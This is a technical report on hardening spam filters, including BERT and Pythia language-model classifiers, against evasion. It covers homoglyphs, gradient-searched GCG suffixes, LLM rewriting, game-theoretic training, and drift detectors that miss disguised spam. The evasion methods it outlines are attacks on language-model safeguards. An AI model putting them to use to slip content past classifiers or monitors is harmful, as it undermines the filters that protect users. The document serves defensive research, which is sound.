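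BERT's removal of control characters is a simple form of normalization. Homoglyphs take more work to normalize. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for encoding text, publishes a list of easily confused characters, which a developer can turn into a conversion table. Applying the table to every message would garble genuine Russian or Greek, so a developer might convert only words that mix alphabets. This would still alter some legitimate text, because bilingual users and some brand names also mix alphabets. The developer should normalize the training messages in the same way, so that the filter learns from the kind of text it will later receive.

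Other disguises can't be safely converted back. A program that turned digits into letters would damage prices, times and passcodes. Spelling correction has to guess the intended word, and spammers can choose misspellings that lead it to the wrong one. Adversarial training is more useful against these disguises, and the held-out test suggests that the robustness it provides carries over fairly well from one kind of mild misspelling to another. Normalization complements it by covering the encoding tricks where the two-attack filter was weakest.

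Normalization discards useful evidence. Few honest senders replace letters in "account" with Cyrillic ones, but a filter that receives only the cleaned text can't detect the substitution. A developer can keep this information by giving the filter the number of converted characters as a separate input, although this again allows the filter to penalize unusual ham.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* suggests that some products don't normalize characters, although it didn't test normalization. Three spam-filtering apps for phones caught between 78.5% and 89.6% of the undisguised spam but only 40% to 43% of the same spam with homoglyphs. If the apps had converted these lookalike characters to Latin letters, the two rates should have been close. The researchers told the apps' developers six months before publication and received no reply. The paper leaves open whether phone networks normalize characters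 in transit.

### Added text and larger models

A sender can add text to a message instead of altering its words. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested hardening against added text. One of their tasks was to classify emails from the Enron-Spam collection, with 20,000 messages for training. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and models from the newer Qwen2.5 family.

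The main attack, GCG, uses the model's gradient to choose ten tokens to add to the end of a message. A second attack, BEAST, adds 25 tokens and uses only the model's outputs. A third adds random tokens. The result is a normal email followed by a string of unrelated words and fragments.

The researchers hardened each model in rounds. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 messages drawn from the pool and from unaltered mail. They also strengthened the attack during training, because otherwise it soon stopped producing adversarial examples. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. These rates also count attacks that made ham look like spam, which spammers have no reason to do, so they are not directly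 comparable with the other attack success rates in this report.

Hardening carried over to some changes in the attack:

- A GCG attack with twice as many search steps as any used in training. Models of all sizes kept their improved resistance.
- BEAST, which is weaker than GCG. Models of all sizes became more resistant to it, roughly in proportion to their gains against GCG.
- GCG text placed nine tenths of the way through the message instead of at the end. Large Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving.

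On the spam task, adversarial training did not make Pythia models of any size reliably resist an attack that placed the added text at the front. However, Howe and colleagues ran this test with only one random starting point because it required a lot of compute.

This failure is surprising because the tokens came from the same kind of search as in training and only their position had changed. Unlike in Tang and Li's study, the added text could not push the spam out of the models' input, because the models read the whole of each email, up to 1,000 tokens. The hardened models may have learned to discount strange text only near the end of a message. A developer could try to prevent this by varying the tokens' position during training.

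Training on a weak attack also gave limited protection against a strong one. Training on random tokens reduced the success rate of GCG, a stronger attack, from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and by less on large models. The attacks in the text-message study placed many of their changes at random, so the near-perfect scores on held-out misspellings may not hold against a sender who searches for the most damaging misspellings.

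Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On the spam task, GCG succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. After adversarial training, larger models adapted better to a moderate change in the attack. The BERT model in the text-message study has 28.8 million weights and would be among the smallest in the Pythia study. A larger filter might therefore have kept more of its robustness against homoglyphs, but neither study tested this.

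### The attacker's cost and the defender's

A sender who searches longer has a better chance of finding something that works. Let ρ be the attack success rate and κ the amount of computation the attacker spends per message. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship with the formula

ρ / (1 − ρ) = c · κ^a,

where they fit the constants c and a to the results for each model. The left side is the odds of success, and doubling the computation multiplies these odds by 2^a. If a were 1, for example, doubling the computation would raise a success rate of 2% to about 3.9%. There is no level of effort at which the attack suddenly starts to work, so a filter that holds up in a short test will usually look worse in a longer one.

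They then compared this with the cost of hardening. For each amount of computation D spent on adversarial training, they estimated the computation A that an attacker needs for a success rate of 2%. On a graph with logarithmic axes the results lie close to a straight line, which means that

A is proportional to D^k.

On the spam task, k was below 1 for every model size. If k were 0.5, for instance, a defender who used four times as much compute on hardening would force the attacker to use only twice as much. The balance was even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. However, with the same compute used for defence, larger models took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues beyond the model sizes they tested.

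Total computation favors the defender more than the growth rates do. On the spam task, attacks that used about a millionth of a model's pretraining computation per message succeeded half the time before hardening and less than 10% of the time afterwards. The hardening used about a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation. Attacking ten messages would therefore use about as much computation as hardening the filter, which the defender does only once to protect all its users.

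That comparison favors the defender only if the attacker has to tailor each message separately. A spammer who finds one version that works can send it to a million people. But GCG requires the model's gradient, which spammers rarely have, and readers might be suspicious of an email that ends in gibberish. Some of GCG's successes may also have come from adding words typical of Enron's ham, and those words would not work in other inboxes.

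### Complete rewriting

A language model can reword an entire message while keeping the request and the link. The reworded message has no odd characters to normalize or misspellings to recognize, so a filter that learned to treat such disguises as signs of spam would find none. Barracuda has observed that attackers already seem to send reworded versions of the same email.

Hotoğlu and colleagues trained six neural-network filters on public email collections and attacked them at the level of characters, words, sentences and whole messages. They did not adversarially train any of the filters, so the results show how well ordinary filters withstand each kind of attack, but not whether adversarial training would help against unseen ones. The accuracies below are for their DistilBERT filter on Enron-Spam, using the word-selection method that did the most damage overall.

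| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97.3% |
| Synonyms | 93.8% |
| Swapped letters | 72.7% |
| Inserted letters | 63.7% |
| Words deleted | 81.3% |
| Ham sentence added to spam | 92.2% |
| Spam sentence added to ham | 76.2% |

Replacing words with synonyms did little damage, but this is only weak evidence that the filter can recognize paraphrased spam. Many of the selected words had no synonym, so much of the text stayed the same. Deleting words did more damage, but it may also have removed the content that made the message work as spam. If so, the result was a different message and not an adversarial example in the sense used here.

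To test the filters on whole messages, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write 500 spam and 500 ham emails. Of the filters they had trained on Enron-Spam, DistilBERT classified 71.0% of the new emails correctly. The other five, none of which used a pretrained language model, scored between 32.2% and 45.6%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the features these five had learned from Enron-Spam made them less accurate than chance on the new emails.

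GPT-3.5 wrote entirely new emails, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of rewriting. The topics, period and style of both spam and ham changed at once. The ham was mail such as cover letters and polite requests for feedback, which may have had little in common with the Enron mail. Of DistilBERT's 290 errors, 280 were in one class, but the paper's tables and text are inconsistent about which class was spam. It is therefore unclear whether the filter mostly let spam through or mostly blocked ham, which would matter a great deal to users.

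A direct test would start with real spam that a hardened filter catches and use a language model to rewrite each message several times. People would check that each rewrite still makes the same request. The tester would run an unhardened filter on the same messages for comparison. The tester would also rewrite some legitimate email to see whether either filter simply flags polished prose. To make the attack adaptive, the language model could keep rewriting a message until the filter let it through or the model ran out of tries.

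There is little reason to expect that training a filter on misspellings will help much in such a test. It teaches the filter to give similar scores to messages that differ by a few characters, but two paraphrases may share hardly any words. To recognize that they mean the same thing, the filter relies mainly on what it learned in pretraining and on the variety of ordinary spam it has seen. DistilBERT's lead over the other five filters is consistent with this, though its architecture also differed from theirs.

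### Which changes of tactic a hardened filter can absorb

An adversarially trained filter should cope with a new disguise if the tokenized message resembles those it trained on. This includes the most common kind of improvisation, where a sender switches from dropping letters to swapping them, and a familiar attack run with a somewhat longer search. There is good evidence for mild misspellings in text messages and short strings added to the end of emails, but much less for heavily garbled words.

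Encoding tricks are less predictable. The two-attack filter nearly doubled the share of homoglyph spam it caught, even without homoglyphs in its training data, but one message in five still got through. That rate is high enough to be useful to a bulk spammer. Because a conversion table can remove most of the problem, developers shouldn't rely on learned robustness here.

Adversarial training is least dependable when the sender puts text in a part of the message where the training attacks never put it, or rewrites the whole message. The failure with text at the front shows that a filter can miss a kind of attack it was trained on when only the position of the text changes.

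A developer can measure a filter's resistance to unseen attacks by leaving each family of attacks out of adversarial training in turn, then testing the filter on the family left out. The worst result is a better guide than the average, because spammers will keep using whichever attack gets through.

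## Hardened filters tested on new datasets and later mail

The held-out tests changed the attack but took their training and test messages from the same collection, while other studies change the messages. In a dataset-swap test, researchers harden a language model on one dataset and attack it on another. In a later-mail test, they train a filter to resist evasion and then run it on mail that arrived after its training data. The dataset swaps suggest that hardening barely carries over to new text, but the later-mail tests suggest that it helps a little, sometimes for years.

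### From ironic tweets to hateful ones

Omar and Mohaisen ran the best-documented dataset swap. They used three pretrained hate-speech classifiers, which they call BERT, RoBERTa and CNERG, and three datasets from TweetEval, a public benchmark of labeled tweets. The task is to decide whether a tweet is ironic, hateful or offensive.

Their attack replaces the most influential words in a tweet with words of similar meaning. They attacked every model on every dataset, then retrained the models on the irony tweets and adversarial examples made from those tweets. Finally, they attacked the hardened models on the hate and offensive tweets.

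| Dataset | Model | Accuracy before hardening, unaltered | Before hardening, under attack | After hardening on irony, under attack | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | RoBERTa | 87.39% | 14.94% | 70.11% | 55.2 |
| Irony | BERT | 92.63% | 12.67% | 78.35% | 65.7 |
| Irony | CNERG | 79.17% | 11.00% | 62.98% | 52.0 |
| Hate | RoBERTa | 86.98% | 11.98% | 18.89% | 6.9 |
| Hate | BERT | 89.12% | 13.36% | 21.67% | 8.3 |
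| Hate | CNERG | 74.34% | 11.86% | 17.45% | 5.6 |
| Offensive | RoBERTa | 88.00% | 6.84% | 12.92% | 6.1 |
| Offensive | BERT | 90.57% | 7.98% | 16.65% | 8.7 |
| Offensive | CNERG | 81.98% | 4.58% | 11.83% | 7.3 |

The gains on hate and offensive tweets were 11% to 14% as large as the same model's gain on irony. Omar and Mohaisen attribute this to a shift in the distribution of the data. They conclude that hardened models will get worse in real use as they receive new data.

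The tables do not support the claim about time. None of the three datasets is a later version of another, and each has a different classification task. A sarcastic tweet about a delayed train is ironic but not hateful, so the correct label for the same text depends on the task. Spam rarely changes in this way. A comparable spam test would involve hardening a filter to recognize advertising and then scoring it on recognizing fraud.

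The paper also omits the hardened models' accuracy on unaltered hate and offensive tweets, which is needed to interpret the result. Before hardening, the attack succeeded on 85% of the hate tweets that BERT had classified correctly. If the hardened BERT model classifies 85% of unaltered hate tweets correctly, its 21.67% accuracy under attack would mean that the attack still succeeds about 75% of the time. If irony training had reduced its accuracy on unaltered hate tweets to chance, or 50%, the same 21.67% would mean a success rate of about 57%. In that case, hardening would have carried over quite well, but the model would no longer be able to detect hate.

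The experiment also lacks a control. A hate-speech classifier would be unlikely to score 92.63% on irony without further training, so Omar and Mohaisen probably trained a separate copy of each model on each dataset for the first round. If so, the "before" scores on hate tweets come from models trained on hate speech, while the "after" scores come from models last trained on irony. The gain then combines the effects of adversarial training and different training data. Attacking a normally trained irony model on the hate tweets would have separated these effects.

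### Two ways of scoring

The irony scores may come from an easier test than the others. Omar and Mohaisen say they split their adversarial examples between training and testing, so the test examples were made to fool the old models. They give no indication that they also attacked the hardened models on irony, though they describe doing so for the hate and offensive tweets.

This difference alone could produce a large gap. Their word-replacement attack follows TextFooler's method. The hardened film-review model discussed earlier resisted nearly all old TextFooler examples, but a new TextFooler attack cut its accuracy to about 32% on the same kind of reviews it had trained on. The score of around 20% on hate tweets looks less like a collapse when compared with 32% than with 78.35%.

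The paper also describes a second program for generating adversarial examples, which rewrites text with a trained encoder and decoder. It does not make clear which program generated the examples for the irony test. The small gains on the other datasets are also uncertain. Each attack used 200 adversarial examples, so a gain of 6 points could be chance, although all six changes were gains.

### The missing test of forgetting

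*Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining* claims in its introduction that hardening loses much of its effect once a developer retrains the model on new data. To test this, a researcher would harden a model on irony tweets, train it further on unaltered tweets from elsewhere, and then attack it on irony again, but none of the paper's tables reports the result of that final attack.

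The models may not have been trained further on unaltered data at all. One passage describes the hate and offensive tweets only as test data, but another mentions retraining each model with samples from a new dataset. If the models were retrained, the scores show how well they resist attacks on the new data, but not whether they lost their resistance to attacks on the old data.

Omar and Mohaisen do propose a way to measure the effect. Let θ′ be the model's weights after an update on new data D′. Their gap is

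average over D′ of L(θ′, x, y) − average over D of L(θ′, x + δ, y),

which is the loss on unaltered new messages minus the loss on old adversarial examples. They give no value for it. The gap would not isolate forgetting in any case, because both terms use the updated model and each uses different messages. If new messages happened to be hard to classify, the gap would grow even if the update had not weakened the model's resistance at all. A direct measure follows the same adversarial examples through the update:

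average over D of [ L(θ′, x + δ, y) − L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

A positive value means the update raised the loss on the old disguises. The paper's tables do not include the data needed to calculate this value.

### Reviews and spam collections

Omar, Choi and colleagues (2022) ran a companion study, *Quantifying the Performance of Adversarial Training on Language Models with Distribution Shifts*, on sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive or negative. In the two results that Omar and Mohaisen quote from it, a hardened BERT model scored 15.75% on film reviews and 19.88% on Yelp business reviews, similar to the hardened model's scores on hate and offensive tweets.

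Sentiment is a better stand-in for spam because the task stays the same when the dataset changes. But the comparison includes no scores from before hardening, so it can't show whether hardening helped. A score of 19.88% would be a useful improvement if the ordinary model scored 5% under the same attack, but no improvement if it scored 20%.

*Adapting to Change*, a 2024 IGI Global chapter, examines BERT, RoBERTa and CNERG using the Enron, Ling and SMS spam collections. Its hypothesis is that the benefits of adversarial training diminish as the models are applied to newer types of data, and it concludes that spam models have to keep evolving to remain effective.

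That conclusion is plausible, but these collections are poorly suited to testing the effect of time. Moving from Enron email to text messages changes not only the date but also the channel, the length of the messages and the people who wrote the ham. Enron's ham is business mail and Ling-Spam's is linguists' mail, so a filter that had learned to recognize ham by the vocabulary of one collection would fail on the other. An ordinary filter would fail in the same way, so only testing hardened and ordinary filters on the same change of collection could show what hardening adds.

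### A sender who moves second

Most tests on later mail come from research that treats spam filtering as a game. Standard adversarial training assumes an attacker who wants to raise the filter's loss as much as possible, but real spammers have other aims. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) note in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* that a fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details. This aim conflicts with an email provider's goal of catching spam while blocking almost no legitimate mail, but the two are not exact opposites.

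In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move, and the other sees it before responding. Here the developer moves first by choosing the filter, because senders can probe the filter before they write their next campaign. Let w be the filter's weights and X the messages after the sender has altered them. F(w, X) is the filter's loss and f(w, X) is the sender's cost. Training then means solving

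min_w max_(X∈S(w)) F(w, X), where S(w) = argmin_X f(w, X).

This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimization contains another. S(w) is the set of responses that minimize the sender's loss when the filter has weights w. If several responses tie, the maximum corresponds to the sender picking the one that harms the filter most, which is why researchers call the model pessimistic. The outer minimum gives the weights that perform best after the sender has responded. If the sender's loss were the negative of the filter's loss, and the sender could use only alterations in Δ, the formula would reduce to the standard objective.

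In Brückner and Scheffer's main version, the sender pays both for being blocked and for altering messages:

f(w, X) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(w·x_i)) + (ρ/n) Σ ½‖x_i − x_i⁰‖².

Here x_i⁰ is the feature vector of the original message, x_i is the altered version, and n is the number of messages. The first term rises with the filter's spam score. The second rises with the size of the alteration, and ρ sets its price. Setting the derivative with respect to x_i to zero gives the sender's best response:

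x_i = x_i⁰ − (σ(w·x_i)/ρ) w.

So the sender shifts each message in the direction opposite the filter's weights, removing features that count toward spam and adding features that count toward ham. The shift is larger when the spam score is higher and when ρ, the penalty for altering a message, is smaller. Suppose a message starts with w·x = 2, a spam score of 0.88, and the squared length of w is 4. If ρ is 1, the sender's best response lowers the score to 0.50. If ρ is 4, it lowers the score to 0.77.

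The squared length of w matters because the same alteration changes the score more when the weights are large. Changing a few words can easily fool a filter that relies heavily on them, so training against this sender favors filters that spread their weight over more evidence.

In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, Brückner and Scheffer (2009) had earlier studied a version in which both players choose at the same time. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing only its own. This model suits a sender who cannot see the filter. The approach requires a unique equilibrium, because if the players choose moves from different equilibria, either can do arbitrarily badly.

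### Results on up to seven years of later email

Brückner and Scheffer (2011) tested these games on four collections of dated email. The first came from an email provider and covers 2007 to 2010. The second combines public mailing lists with spam from Guenter's archive, from 1999 to 2006. The third is private mail from 2005 to 2010, and the fourth is TREC 2007, a public test collection covering about three months.

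Each method was used to train 20 filters, each on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest 4,000 emails. The remaining mail was divided into 20 consecutive periods, and the filters' F1 scores were compared in each. The filters classified emails only by which words they contained, and none used a language model.

Four collections with 20 periods each gave 80 comparisons for every pair of methods. The Stackelberg filter did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. The Nash filter did better than logistic regression in 72 and worse in none. The Stackelberg and Nash filters differed little, with 16 wins to 14.

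A version that assumed the sender only wants to do damage did less well than the main Stackelberg filter, which assumes a sender with realistic aims. It won 9 comparisons against the main filter and lost 48. Against logistic regression, it won 29 and lost none.

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, repeated the later-mail test for Nash filters with similar results. They also ran a simulation that shows the downside of hardening. They trained an ordinary filter and a Nash filter on old mail, then tested both on other mail from the same period, before and after altering it as a Nash sender would. The table gives F1 for the logistic regression versions.

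| Collection | Ordinary filter, mail unchanged | Nash filter, mail unchanged | Ordinary filter, sender responds | Nash filter, sender responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, hardening reduced performance by 0.033 when senders did not respond to the filter and improved it by only 0.013 when they did. If these were the only two cases, the Nash filter would be worth using only if senders responded more than about 72% of the time. On the mailing lists, the break-even point is about 14%. The simulation also favors the Nash filter, because the simulated sender behaves exactly as the model predicts.

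### What the wins on later mail could mean

The later-mail test contained no simulated attack, so the Nash and Stackelberg filters must have handled real changes in the mail better. Their game-based training may have prepared them for the spammers' moves, as intended. The TREC 2007 results fit this explanation, since that mail had little time to change and the game-based filters had only a slight advantage. However, every method scored highly on that collection, which left less room for differences.

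Another explanation is that 400 messages are too few to train a filter that counts hundreds of thousands of distinct words. Discouraging large weights helps then, even if no sender is trying to evade the filter. Brückner and Scheffer found that the advantage shrank as they increased the training set towards 3,200 emails, and Brückner and colleagues likewise conclude that the benefit is greatest for small to medium training sets. A provider with millions of labeled messages could expect a smaller gain. It would also face much longer training, because one version of the Nash filter took up to 150 times as long to train as its ordinary counterpart.

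Some of the improvement may also come from flagging more mail. Brückner and Scheffer prove that, for a sender with a simpler cost function, the game is equivalent to an existing method, a support vector machine with uneven margins, which requires spam to score well above the decision boundary but lets ham score closer to it. The game version beat ordinary logistic regression 48 times and lost 6, but lowering an ordinary filter's threshold might have had part of the same effect. Neither paper reports what share of ham the filters blocked in later mail, so F1 alone cannot rule out this explanation.

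Developers also need to choose ρ, the penalty for altering a message, before they know how much spammers will change their messages. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it by training on the oldest mail and tuning on slightly newer mail. Changing ρ barely affected F1 on the newer mail but clearly affected it on the later test mail. Even the most recent training messages were too different from future mail to help estimate how much evasion to expect.

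### Limiting the sender's moves

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, apply the game to a setup closer to language-model filters. They use BERT to turn each email into a vector of 512 numbers, then train a logistic regression filter on the vectors. The training adjusts only the logistic regression weights, so it does not harden BERT itself.

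Their earlier model, in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024), let the sender produce any data. They now argue that this is unrealistic, using the example of a phishing email that reads "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it". Rewording it to warn that the account is in danger gives a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.992 to the original. Replacing it with random letters gives a similarity of 0.735 and a lower value of the function the sender minimises, 0.443 compared with 0.869. An unrestricted sender would therefore choose the random letters, even though they couldn't deceive anyone.

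The new model therefore adds a limit:

S(w) = argmin_X { f(w, X) : cos(x_i, x_i⁰) ≥ r for every i }.

Each altered vector must keep a cosine similarity of at least r to the original. Benfield and colleagues set r to 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, which let the vector turn by at most about 26, 8 and 2.6 degrees. They also limited the sender to altering 1, 2, 5 or 10 of the training messages.

The 2011 method could not use this limit because its solution requires the sender to have a single best response, which it gets by measuring alterations by straight-line distance. Under the new model, the sender can have many equally good responses, because lowering one feature and raising another can leave w·x unchanged. The pessimistic rule for choosing among them then affects training.

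Cosine similarity is an imperfect way to limit changes in meaning. It depends only on a vector's direction. Halving all 512 numbers therefore leaves the similarity at 1, but it also halves w·x, which would lower a spam score from 0.88 to 0.73. As with FreeLB, some permitted vectors may also not correspond to any text a person could write.

### Results by test year

Benfield and colleagues tested the model on a TREC 2006 collection of 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2006. They trained on the earliest 2,000 and divided the rest by year into eight test sets. The share of spam varied from 20.7% to 39.4% between years, so they used a measure called P4 instead of F1:

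P4 = 4·TP·TN / [4·TP·TN + (TP + TN)(FP + FN)].

TP and FN are the numbers of spam messages caught and missed, and TN and FP are the numbers of ham messages delivered and blocked. A filter that flags everything delivers no ham, so its P4 is zero. P4 also varies less than F1 when the share of spam changes. For a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, a drop in the share of spam from 39.4% to 20.7% lowers F1 from 0.967 to 0.956 but P4 only from 0.973 to 0.972. A fall in P4 across these years would therefore mostly reflect the filter's errors.

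The ordinary logistic regression filter generally got worse in later years. The restricted and unrestricted game models beat it in every test year. The 2011 Stackelberg model beat logistic regression in many years but generally scored below the two newer models, except in 2006. The restricted model did somewhat better than the unrestricted one. The paper plots these yearly scores but doesn't list them.

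The game model's win in every year is weaker evidence than it seems, because Benfield and colleagues tried 12 combinations of settings and plotted the best classifier for each year. A developer cannot choose settings that way, since next year's scores don't exist yet. If hardening had no effect and each combination had an independent 50% chance of beating the ordinary filter in a given year, the best of the 12 would still win in all eight years 99.8% of the time. The actual combinations were not independent, so the figure would be lower, but choosing the best result each year still gives the game model a large advantage.

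The paper's tests of individual settings avoid this problem and suggest a small effect. For each setting, Benfield and colleagues calculated the distance between the hardened and ordinary filters' P4 scores as the square root of the sum of the squared yearly differences. This distance counts declines as well as gains. The largest they list is 0.0214, so under these settings P4 differed by at most about two points in any one year. If the difference was spread evenly over the eight years, it was less than one point a year.

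Letting the sender alter 10 messages gave the best results in 2001 and 2006, but smaller numbers did better in 2002 and 2003. The loosest similarity limit, 0.9, consistently gave the lowest median score. Anticipating some evasion seems useful, but the right amount varied from year to year, much as ρ was hard to estimate in the earlier games.

The restricted model's clearest advantage is consistency. Benfield and colleagues trained both models from 100 random sets of initial weights. The restricted model's scores varied much less than those of the unrestricted model, which needed many attempts to find a good filter. Consistency matters because a developer has to choose one filter before the new mail arrives.

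They ran the same comparison on Amazon product reviews from 1998 to 2012, separating fake reviews from legitimate ones. The ordinary classifier did not steadily decline, but the restricted model still did best. Since there was little decay to prevent, the improvement probably came from something else, such as choosing the best settings for each year. Part of the improvement on spam may have come from the same thing.

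### Why the two kinds of test disagree

The tweet experiments and the later-mail tests measure different things, so their results do not contradict each other.

| | Swap between tweet datasets | Later-mail tests |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the test data | A different question for the model to answer | The same question on newer mail |
| Part that the training hardens | A language model | Weights on word features or fixed BERT vectors |
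| Attack on the test data | Yes | No |
| Main measure | Accuracy under attack | F1 or P4 on unaltered mail |

One filter could produce both kinds of result. In a hypothetical example, an ordinary filter catches 80% of next year's spam and a hardened filter catches 83%. After a strong attack on the same spam, the ordinary filter catches 20% and the hardened one 28%. Researchers testing on later mail would report that hardening still helps after a year. In a dataset-swap study, they would report that the hardened filter misses 72% of the attacked messages and conclude that hardening has failed.

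Two recent papers on optimization methods combine features of both designs. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) trains spam classifiers against a sender who responds, and penalizes the sender for altering the features that vary most across emails. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) uses a similar game on TREC 2006, TREC 2007, Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam to examine whether such training makes a filter depend less on the quirks of one collection. The task is still spam detection when the collection changes, unlike in the move from irony to hate speech. But the source of the mail changes along with its date, and none of the four collections contains recent spam.

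Neither kind of test measures whether a hardened language-model filter resists new attacks on later spam better than an ordinary one. Good scores on unaltered later mail are weak evidence of that resistance. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) found that adapting a language model to a new task often made it more vulnerable to attack, even when its scores on unaltered text improved. A filter could therefore score higher on later mail and still be easier for a spammer to fool.

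Researchers could run a better test on existing mail by applying the time-ordered procedure described earlier to the dated collections used in the later-mail tests.

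## When to retrain

In the tests on later mail, each filter stayed fixed while the mail changed. An operator can retrain the filter, but each retraining costs money and needs newly labeled messages. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes periodic retraining, which follows a fixed schedule, from informed retraining, which starts when a drift detector detects a significant change in the data. An operator can also update the filter continuously, adjusting its weights slightly whenever new labels arrive.

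The operator also has to choose the training data. A sliding window keeps only recent messages, while full-history retraining uses both old and new ones. A filter trained on a sliding window adapts faster, but if it is trained in November on the last six months of mail, its training data includes none of the previous December's scams.

### How long to wait

Suppose recall falls by a each week after a retraining. V spam messages arrive each week, each miss costs k, and a retraining costs C. After t weeks, the filter misses Vat more messages a week than it did at first, at a cost of kVat. Over an interval of T weeks, this adds up to kVaT²/2, or an average of kVaT/2 a week. The total weekly cost is therefore

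C/T + kVaT/2.

The first term is the cost of retraining. The second is what *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) calls a staleness cost, the cost of keeping an old model. Setting the derivative, −C/T² + kVa/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2C/(kVa)).

With invented values of C = $2,000, V = 100,000, a = 0.002 (0.2 percentage points a week) and k = $0.05, kVa is $10 and T is √400, or 20 weeks. Recall falls by four percentage points before each retraining, and the total cost is $200 a week. Retraining every 10 or every 40 weeks would cost $250 a week, so a rough estimate of a is enough.

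Larger operators should retrain more often. Kumaran (2019), a product manager for Gmail security, reported that the service had 1.5 billion monthly users. With 1,000 times as much spam as in the example and the same costs, the best interval would be about four days. Hardening lengthens the interval if having to search for new adversarial examples each time makes retraining more expensive. If C were four times as high, the interval would double to 40 weeks.

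The formula leaves out the cost of blocking ham. If U ham messages arrive each week, the false-positive rate rises by b per week, and each blocked ham message costs m, then kVa becomes kVa + mUb. With U = 100,000, b = 0.0001 and m = $1, the best interval falls from 20 weeks to 14.

The formula assumes a steady decline, so it doesn't work when spammers suddenly change tactics. Suppose that three weeks after a retraining, they adopt a disguise that cuts recall by 30 points. The extra misses would cost $1,500 a week, or $25,500 by the next scheduled retraining 17 weeks later. An immediate retraining would pay for itself in under ten days if it fixed the problem.

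Setting a to its long-run average does not help. One 30-point drop every 150 weeks also averages 0.002 a week, so the formula again gives a 20-week schedule, which costs $200 a week. An operator who retrained only after each drop, and took two weeks to notice and fix it, would pay $5,000 every 150 weeks, or about $33 a week. When spam changes in jumps, noticing them quickly saves more money than choosing the right retraining interval.

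Some sudden changes in spam don't require retraining, because an operator can block a campaign's link within minutes. Imam (2021), in *Adversary-Aware, Machine Learning-based Detection of Spam in Twitter Hashtags*, combines adversarial training of a spam-image detector with manually updated lists of blocked and allowed items.

### How a drift detector works

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is a widely used detector. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, uses it to monitor a classifier's errors. For a spam filter it would work like this:

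1. When the correct label for a message arrives, the program records 1 if the filter was wrong and 0 if it was right.
2. It adds the result to a window of recent results.
3. It splits the window into an older and a newer part, at various points, and compares their error rates.
4. If the difference is too large to be plausible as chance, it reports drift and drops the older part. The report can start a retraining.

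The limit in step 4 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray by chance. In its basic form, the two error rates must differ by more than

√( ½ × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) × ln(2/δ) ),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of results in the two parts and δ is the accepted chance of a false alarm. ADWIN's own limit is somewhat stricter, because it tests many splits. With δ = 0.002 and 1,000 results in each part, the error rate has to change by 8.3 percentage points. With 10,000 in each part, 2.6 points are enough.

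This detector may miss evasive messages because it needs the correct label to record an error, and it won't have one if a disguised message reaches the inbox and nobody reports it. Even with perfect labels, a campaign may be too small to trigger the detector. If a new disguise appears in 5% of all messages and always works, the error rate rises by at most five points, which is below the limit for 1,000 results in each part.

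Another kind of detector needs no labels because it monitors the filter's confidence. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes detectors that compare the model's confidence on new data with its past confidence, sometimes with a lower warning threshold that prompts closer monitoring. This works if unfamiliar messages get scores near the middle of the range, but disguised spam can also make the filter confident that it is ham.

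Many missed spam messages get low scores. Zeynalov and Mammadli (2026), in *Temporal Context-Aware Spam Detection Using Transformer-Based NLP Models*, evaluated a filter for text messages that businesses send to their customers. The filter predicts which messages phone carriers will flag as spam. Out of 10,000 flagged messages, it missed 872 at a threshold of 0.5, and 744 of those scored below 0.30. A monitor that looked for scores near the threshold would have ignored most of these misses. Nothing indicates that the senders disguised the messages to fool this filter, so the figures show only that low-scoring misses are common. A monitor is more likely to catch an attacker who stops altering a message as soon as it gets through, because that message may score just below the threshold.

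Standard drift detectors also don't indicate how much data from after the change an operator needs to retrain reliably (*When to Retrain after Drift*, 2026). An operator who retrains on only the first dozen examples of a new scam may have to retrain again a week later.

### Schedules against triggers

Dasari compared retraining on a fixed schedule with two triggers for retraining, using simulated data and data on network intrusions and loan defaults. One trigger was ADWIN, and the other fired when the recent error rate passed a fixed level. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and the old model stayed in use while a new one was training. The table gives average accuracy after the drift for models that did not change between retrainings.

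| Data | Fixed schedule | Error threshold | ADWIN | Never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 65.8% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.5% |
| Network intrusions | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% |
| Loan defaults | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% |

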